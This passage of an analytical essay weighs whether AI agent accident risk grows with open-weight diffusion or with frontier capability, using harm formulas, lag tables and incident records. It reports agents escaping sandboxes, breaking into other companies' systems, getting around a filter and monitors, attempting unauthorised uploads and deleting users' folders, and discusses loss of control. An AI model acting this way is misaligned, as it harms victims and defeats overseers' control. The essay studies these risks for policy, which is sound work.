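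Such a country could start with its hosting firms, since a few large ones may hold many of the exposed servers. It could also use its own purchases. If the health ministry required every public hospital to limit its agents' permissions and report failures, it would improve safety in those hospitals and could create the critical mass that Kunreuther and Heal describe. In the ten-company example, a government that ran six of the companies could persuade the other four to follow without passing a law.

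It can also protect itself against careless partners abroad. When Kunreuther and Heal wrote, the Israeli airline El Al screened bags that arrived from other airlines, while the rest relied on one another's screening. A hospital can do the same with incoming messages from agents, for example by having ordinary software check every delivery date and payment against the original order. This lowers q even if the sender does nothing, but the hospital must pay for checks that the sender could perhaps have made more cheaply.

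A small country would see few accidents involving any one model, so its incident reports would be most useful when combined with other countries' reports. Its authorities could report a suspected fault to the developer and ask for a fix, but they couldn't force a foreign company to make one. They could still tell domestic deployers to stop using the model for a particular task, and a hospital under their supervision would have to comply even though it would still have the weights.

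## Whether the risk grows with diffusion or with frontier capability

A government that supervises hospitals and hosting firms but no frontier developer can do a lot to reduce accidents if most come from the spread of ordinary models, but much less if most come from the most capable models, which foreign companies train and test. Multiplying the number of runs by the accident rate and the damage per accident is too crude a way to compare these possibilities, because it leaves out failures that happen together and failures that trigger others.

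### A fuller model of expected harm

Two more factors fill the gap:

expected harm = n × p × s × m × k

As before, n is the exposure. The chance that a run starts a failure is p, and the average damage from one failure on its own is s. The spread multiplier m is the average number of systems a failure reaches, including the first, so it is 1 if nothing spreads. The crowding factor k allows for damage that grows faster than the number of failures.

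Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, so it affects expected harm only through k. Suppose X failures on the same day cost s × X, plus an extra b × X² because the victims compete for the same technicians or ambulances. The average of X² is the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

k = 1 + (b/s) × (average + variance ÷ average)

If 1,000 deployers have an average of 10 failures a day in total, and b is 1% of s, then k is about 1.1 when failures are independent, 2.1 when their correlation is 0.1, and 11 when all the deployers always fail together. The full product is still an approximation, because a fault that spreads also makes failures coincide.

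| Factor | Effect of diffusion | Effect of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (n) | Rises directly | Rises, because people find more uses for a better model |
| Failure rate (p) | Probably rises as less experienced deployers join | Falls on a given task, but people then assign harder tasks |
| Damage per failure (s) | Rises if agents move into hospitals or power grids | Rises with greater skill and wider permissions |
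| Spread (m) | Rises as more agents connect | Could rise or fall |
| Crowding (k) | Rises if newcomers choose the same few models | May rise, if better models make more similar mistakes |

Although exposure depends mainly on diffusion and damage mainly on capability, damage can also grow when existing models are put to more critical uses. The same model can do more harm at a power company than in a marketing office. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States and that adoption is outpacing safeguards.

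Because the factors multiply, there is often no single way to divide the harm between them. If the number of runs and the damage per failure both double, harm rises from 1 to 4. Either change alone would have added 1. The remaining 1 required both changes, so there is no more reason to attribute it to one hypothesis than to the other.

It is easier to ask which factor is growing faster. OpenRouter's traffic grew about 29-fold in the year to November 2026. Total exposure probably grew more slowly, since some of those customers came from other services. If it had grown that fast, greater capability would have had to make the average run 29 times as harmful to contribute equally to the risk. Such an increase is hard to believe for an agent that files invoices, but more plausible for one that can now break into another company's systems and could not a year ago.

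### Ten times as many failures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that frontier operators run their agents 500 million times a year in total, and that deployers of open-weight models do the same. The frontier operators' agents fail once in 10 million runs. The open-weight deployers' agents fail once in a million, perhaps because fewer of these deployers test their systems. The frontier operators then have 50 failures a year and the open-weight deployers have 500, so the frontier operators do more harm only if their average failure is more than ten times as severe.

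That bar is lower than it may seem, because a few disasters can account for most of the average cost. If an ordinary failure costs $1,000 in either group, but one frontier failure in 500 costs $10 million, the frontier operators will have such a disaster about once in ten years. Their expected cost is then about $1.05 million a year, compared with $500,000 for the open-weight deployers. Yet in nine years out of ten there is no disaster, and the frontier operators' failures cost only about $50,000. A typical year would therefore make the open-weight deployers look ten times as harmful, although in the long run they do less than half as much harm.

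Now suppose that open-weight models catch up, so that one in 500 of their failures also costs $10 million. With 500 failures a year, the deployers can expect one disaster every year, and their expected cost jumps to about $10.5 million. The frontier operators had the dangerous capability first, but the deployers' total soon overtakes theirs. If the deployers start L months later and then do harm r times as fast, they draw level after another

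L / (r − 1) months

With a lag of six months and r = 10, this takes about 20 days. Real deployers would take longer, because they don't all adopt a model on the day it appears and most would widen an agent's permissions gradually.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Developers with the most money do seem likely to reach new capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model:

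performance = f(money spent on computation for training)

Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, as chips get cheaper and training methods need less computation. More people can therefore afford to reach that level, which is called the access effect. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. There is also a performance effect, in which the same budget buys a better model. Large developers benefit from this too, so they stay ahead while others reach the performance that large developers had earlier.

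Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. As more people become able to build equally capable models, coordination becomes harder, and accidents and misuse become more likely. Their argument therefore fits the frontier-capability hypothesis at first and the diffusion hypothesis later. A new kind of accident should first happen at a frontier developer, and most later accidents of that kind should happen elsewhere.

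An open release speeds up the second stage. The access effect normally lowers the cost of training gradually, but someone who downloads finished weights pays nothing for training and needs only a machine to run them. The largest models need an expensive machine, which delays small deployers, though not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

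The leaders' advantage also matters less for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. If reading invoices is similar, frontier models will soon have no advantage at it, and accidents with invoices will depend on how many companies use agents to process them and how carefully they do it.

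### How far open-weight models are behind

Open-weight models currently lag closed models by about three to seven months, depending on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

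| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka, December 2026) | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Raschka, December 2026) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months |

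The 93-day lag includes the 29 days since Kimi's weights came out, during which it kept growing. The lag on the day of release is more useful for assessing accident risk, because it is the time between the public's first access to a capability and the point when nobody can withdraw it. That lag was 64 days for Kimi and ranged from 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Ergo) for other leading releases.

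Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity on Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report its score as 160 in *The Epoch Brief*, between the scores of two closed OpenAI models from March and April. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

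These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Mantell and Stewart also describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. High test scores would understate the failure rate of an agent that often bungles real work.

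Raschka points out that developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the frontier developer has longer to discover a problem than the public lag implies, but others benefit from that time only if the developer tells them about the problem.

Capability scores don't measure safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology but refused none of the risky tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Refusals mainly concern misuse, so this is little evidence of whether GLM-5.2 deletes the wrong folder, and its capability score doesn't show that either.

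Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in a sandbox. A careless company that gives last year's model the password to its accounts probably has a more dangerous agent than a cautious company that gives the newest open-weight model read-only access, even though the older model is further behind by Raschka's measure.

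### Whether the lag gives deployers time to adapt

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* defines an adaptation buffer as the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Policymakers can monitor the frontier by tracking the few most expensive models, she writes, but any fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, becomes cheaper to build every year. She argues that trying to stop its spread indefinitely would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail. She would rather use the buffer to strengthen defences, and lengthen it by forecasting dangers earlier and keeping new frontier models private for a while.

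Her argument is about misuse, and she explicitly excludes the danger that AI systems themselves escape human control, but it also applies to some accidents. For example, after OpenAI's coding agent deleted users' home folders, anyone who planned to give an open-weight agent full access could take precautions before a comparable model became available. The buffer works in such cases because the mistake comes from how capable agents generally behave.

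Many accidents in open-weight deployments have causes other than frontier capability. Qwen's attempted upload was peculiar to that model, so no frontier developer could have warned of it. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and deployers can expose servers by mistake, whatever the model's age. The capability lag between frontier and open-weight models therefore provides no advance warning of these accidents.

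Misuse and accidents also require different people to adapt. A power grid operator can strengthen the grid once and make misuse harder for every attacker, but each deployer has to change its own settings to prevent accidents. Some owners of open Ollama servers had not fixed a serious flaw after more than a year, so 64 days would be far too short for them.

In one respect, though, accidents are easier to prepare for than attacks, because partial adaptation brings a proportional benefit. If half of all deployers put their agents in a sandbox that prevents a certain kind of accidental deletion, and they use their agents as much as everyone else, the number of such deletions should fall by half. Improving security at half of all banks may reduce thefts by less than half, because thieves can turn to the banks that are still unprotected.

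### Loss of control in open-weight models

The forum post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* discusses the danger that Toner leaves aside. In 2024, its author asked several researchers why they studied loss of control almost entirely inside frontier companies. They usually answered that the companies' best models would stay ahead, so any dangerous behaviour would appear in them first and the world would have time to react.

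The post disputes nearly every step of that answer. A company might not report what it found, and researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning. Other developers might keep publishing weights, and one such release would be enough. Governments have not committed to stopping such a release, and a rule would need to be enforced worldwide within about a year. The author does not want such a rule today, partly because enforcing it might require severe penalties and mass surveillance. He or she asks researchers to look for alternatives while there is time.

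The first of these objections has weakened a little in 2026, because OpenAI has disclosed many incidents, though not always quickly. The objection about other developers looks stronger, because several companies now publish the weights of models that are months behind the frontier. The post's point about precautions matters most for accidents. A frontier company has some budget and some motive to keep its agents under control, but a few of the thousands of deployers will have neither.

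If an agent ever became capable of doing catastrophic damage after a single mistake, the risk would grow with both frontier capability and diffusion. Each additional careless deployer would then add another chance of catastrophe, whereas more deployers of less capable agents would only mean more small accidents. But an agent that escaped from a small deployer might still face defenders with better models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their lead in this way, but warn that attack may be much easier than defence in some fields, such as biotechnology.

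Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion in a passage that the post quotes, arguing that open models should be significantly safer from unintentional harm because many people can examine them. Cohere's discovery of Qwen's attempted upload partly supports him, but finding a fault doesn't get the fix to every deployer.

### Access and resilience

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could keep capable models from spreading. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. He argued that malicious users could get a comparable model elsewhere, and he objected to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. The availability of other models matters for accidents too. If American companies stopped publishing weights, exposure to accidents would barely change, because most of the popular open-weight models are already Chinese.

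Supporters of open models can also point to Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, which used a Chinese open-weight model after American ones refused some of the work. This is a good example of access reducing the damage from a frontier accident, but it is one case, and a provider could solve the same problem by exempting known security teams from its restrictions. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher, told Hall that some providers already give special access to people who study defence, though academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

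Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They put more weight on society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. If so, exposure in hospitals and banks will grow more slowly than capability scores, and these institutions would have longer to prepare than one would expect from a 64-day lag. The steep rise in traffic during 2026 is a reason for caution about this conclusion, although much of it may come from programmers, who can adopt a new model in an afternoon.

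Resilience helps under either hypothesis. A company with good backups loses less when an agent deletes its files, so s falls whether the agent runs on a frontier model or a small derivative. Backups would do little, however, against an agent that publishes confidential records.

### Comparing the incident records

The most serious documented accidents of 2026 came from frontier developers' own agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack on Hugging Face the most severe the company had seen. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a round-up of press reports, lists several more. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website, posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and caused a shutdown at RubyGems, a service for programmers. A Meta model escaped a badly configured sandbox and got into another company's systems.

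The Hugging Face attack and the leak of users' images came from OpenAI's internal training and testing, so they could have happened even if nobody had published a model's weights. They are good evidence that capable agents can do serious damage before they are released to customers. This supports the capability hypothesis for severe accidents, although OpenAI's testing methods probably contributed.

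A far larger number of less serious incidents is under investigation. Madison Mills of Axios (2026) reports in *Scoop* that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitors. Some happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which researchers deliberately provoked bad behaviour. Most were not known to have harmed anyone.

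That total is a poor guide to the rate of incidents. Mills's sources said that the companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage is enough to produce tens of thousands of incidents. In one experiment, Anthropic designed a task that the agent could not finish without escaping its sandbox, and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts. Because the task required escape, the percentage can't be used to estimate how often agents would try to escape during ordinary work.

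A fair count for open-weight deployers would also have to include their failed and harmless attempts. The 10,000 hypothetical companies running Qwen would alone produce about 36,500 attempted uploads a year, so one rare fault in one model could match the frontier companies' total. Hardly any of these attempts would be discovered. Frontier developers record what their agents do, employ people to read the records and face questions from journalists, whereas a small firm with a private server may keep no records.

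The number of accidents on public record is

actual accidents × chance that someone notices × chance that someone discloses

In the earlier example, frontier operators had 50 failures and open-weight deployers had 500. If the frontier operators noticed 80% of their failures and disclosed half of those, the public would hear of 20. If the open-weight deployers noticed 10% of theirs and disclosed a tenth of those, the public would hear of 5. Frontier operators would then seem to have four times as many failures as open-weight deployers, when they actually had a tenth as many.

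The frontier record is also incomplete, because monitoring there is far from perfect. Parekh cites a report that OpenAI's agents sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data service between April and June and got around a filter meant to block them. The public learned of this only in September, from outside researchers. When an agent found a way out of its sandbox on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but training continued until someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later.

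This bias affects severe accidents less, because the victim usually notices them. Hugging Face would have investigated a break-in by a small company's agents too, though it might not have worked out who owned them. The shortage of famous disasters among open-weight deployers is therefore some evidence that such disasters are rarer among them, but the shortage of reported small accidents is almost no evidence that those are rarer too.

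Even for disasters, a lack of reports is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose outsiders would hear of half of all disasters among open-weight deployers, and they hear of none in a year. If the expected number of disasters that year is μ, the chance of hearing of none is e^(−μ/2), which stays above 5% until μ reaches about 6. A year without reports would therefore be compatible with up to six expected disasters.

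### What to look for after the next open release

When an open release is widely adopted, some deployers switch to the new model while others stay with the old one. This offers a natural experiment for testing whether the risk grows with diffusion or with frontier capability.

| What to measure | If diffusion matters more | If capability matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with the new model | Rise roughly in line with its use | Serious ones appear early, while few people use it |
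| Accidents with the old model | Keep rising if more people use it | Stay minor however many people use it |
| Damage per accident on similar work | About the same for both models | Clearly greater for the new model |
| Frontier developers' earlier accidents | A poor guide to what deployers experience | Deployers have similar ones some months later |

A company that hosts several open-weight models could most easily compare their accident rates. It already knows how often customers run each model, but would need them to report accidents. If it compared models among the same customers in the same month, differences in how readily people report would mostly cancel out. A model's accident rate could still rise as less careful customers joined. That would be evidence that the risk grows with diffusion, because the model's weights had not changed.

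Deployments of Kimi K3.1 Pro could also help show whether capability was the main cause of the July attack on Hugging Face. The model scores higher than any public model did in July, though the attackers' unreleased model may have been stronger. If capability was the main cause, deployers who give Kimi agents difficult tasks, network access and weak supervision should soon see similar escapes. If many deployers do this for a year, keep good records and find nothing comparable, then something particular to OpenAI's tests, such as the impossible exercises, probably mattered more.

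Recent predictions about misuse show why the measurements should be chosen beforehand. When Anthropic announced its closed model Claude Mythos in April 2026, some commentators said it would be a disaster in the wrong hands. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, considered GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to match Mythos's level. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he wrote that little seemed to have changed and that the predictions looked wrong. Within weeks, a wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks led people to call the month "Black October".

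In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also conceded that he should have defined "fine" when he wrote that the world would be "more or less fine". Both sides could claim some support from the events of October. Closed models can find software flaws too, so the timing alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. To avoid the same argument next time, a prediction about accidents would need to specify, before the release, the kind of accident, the period and the number of runs.

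With good data, researchers could answer the question fairly quickly for common accidents. If a model's use doubles and reported accidents rise from 100 a month to 200, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. For disasters that happen about once a year, detecting a doubling in their rate would take more than a decade of records before the change in use and another decade after it, and the models would have changed many times by then.
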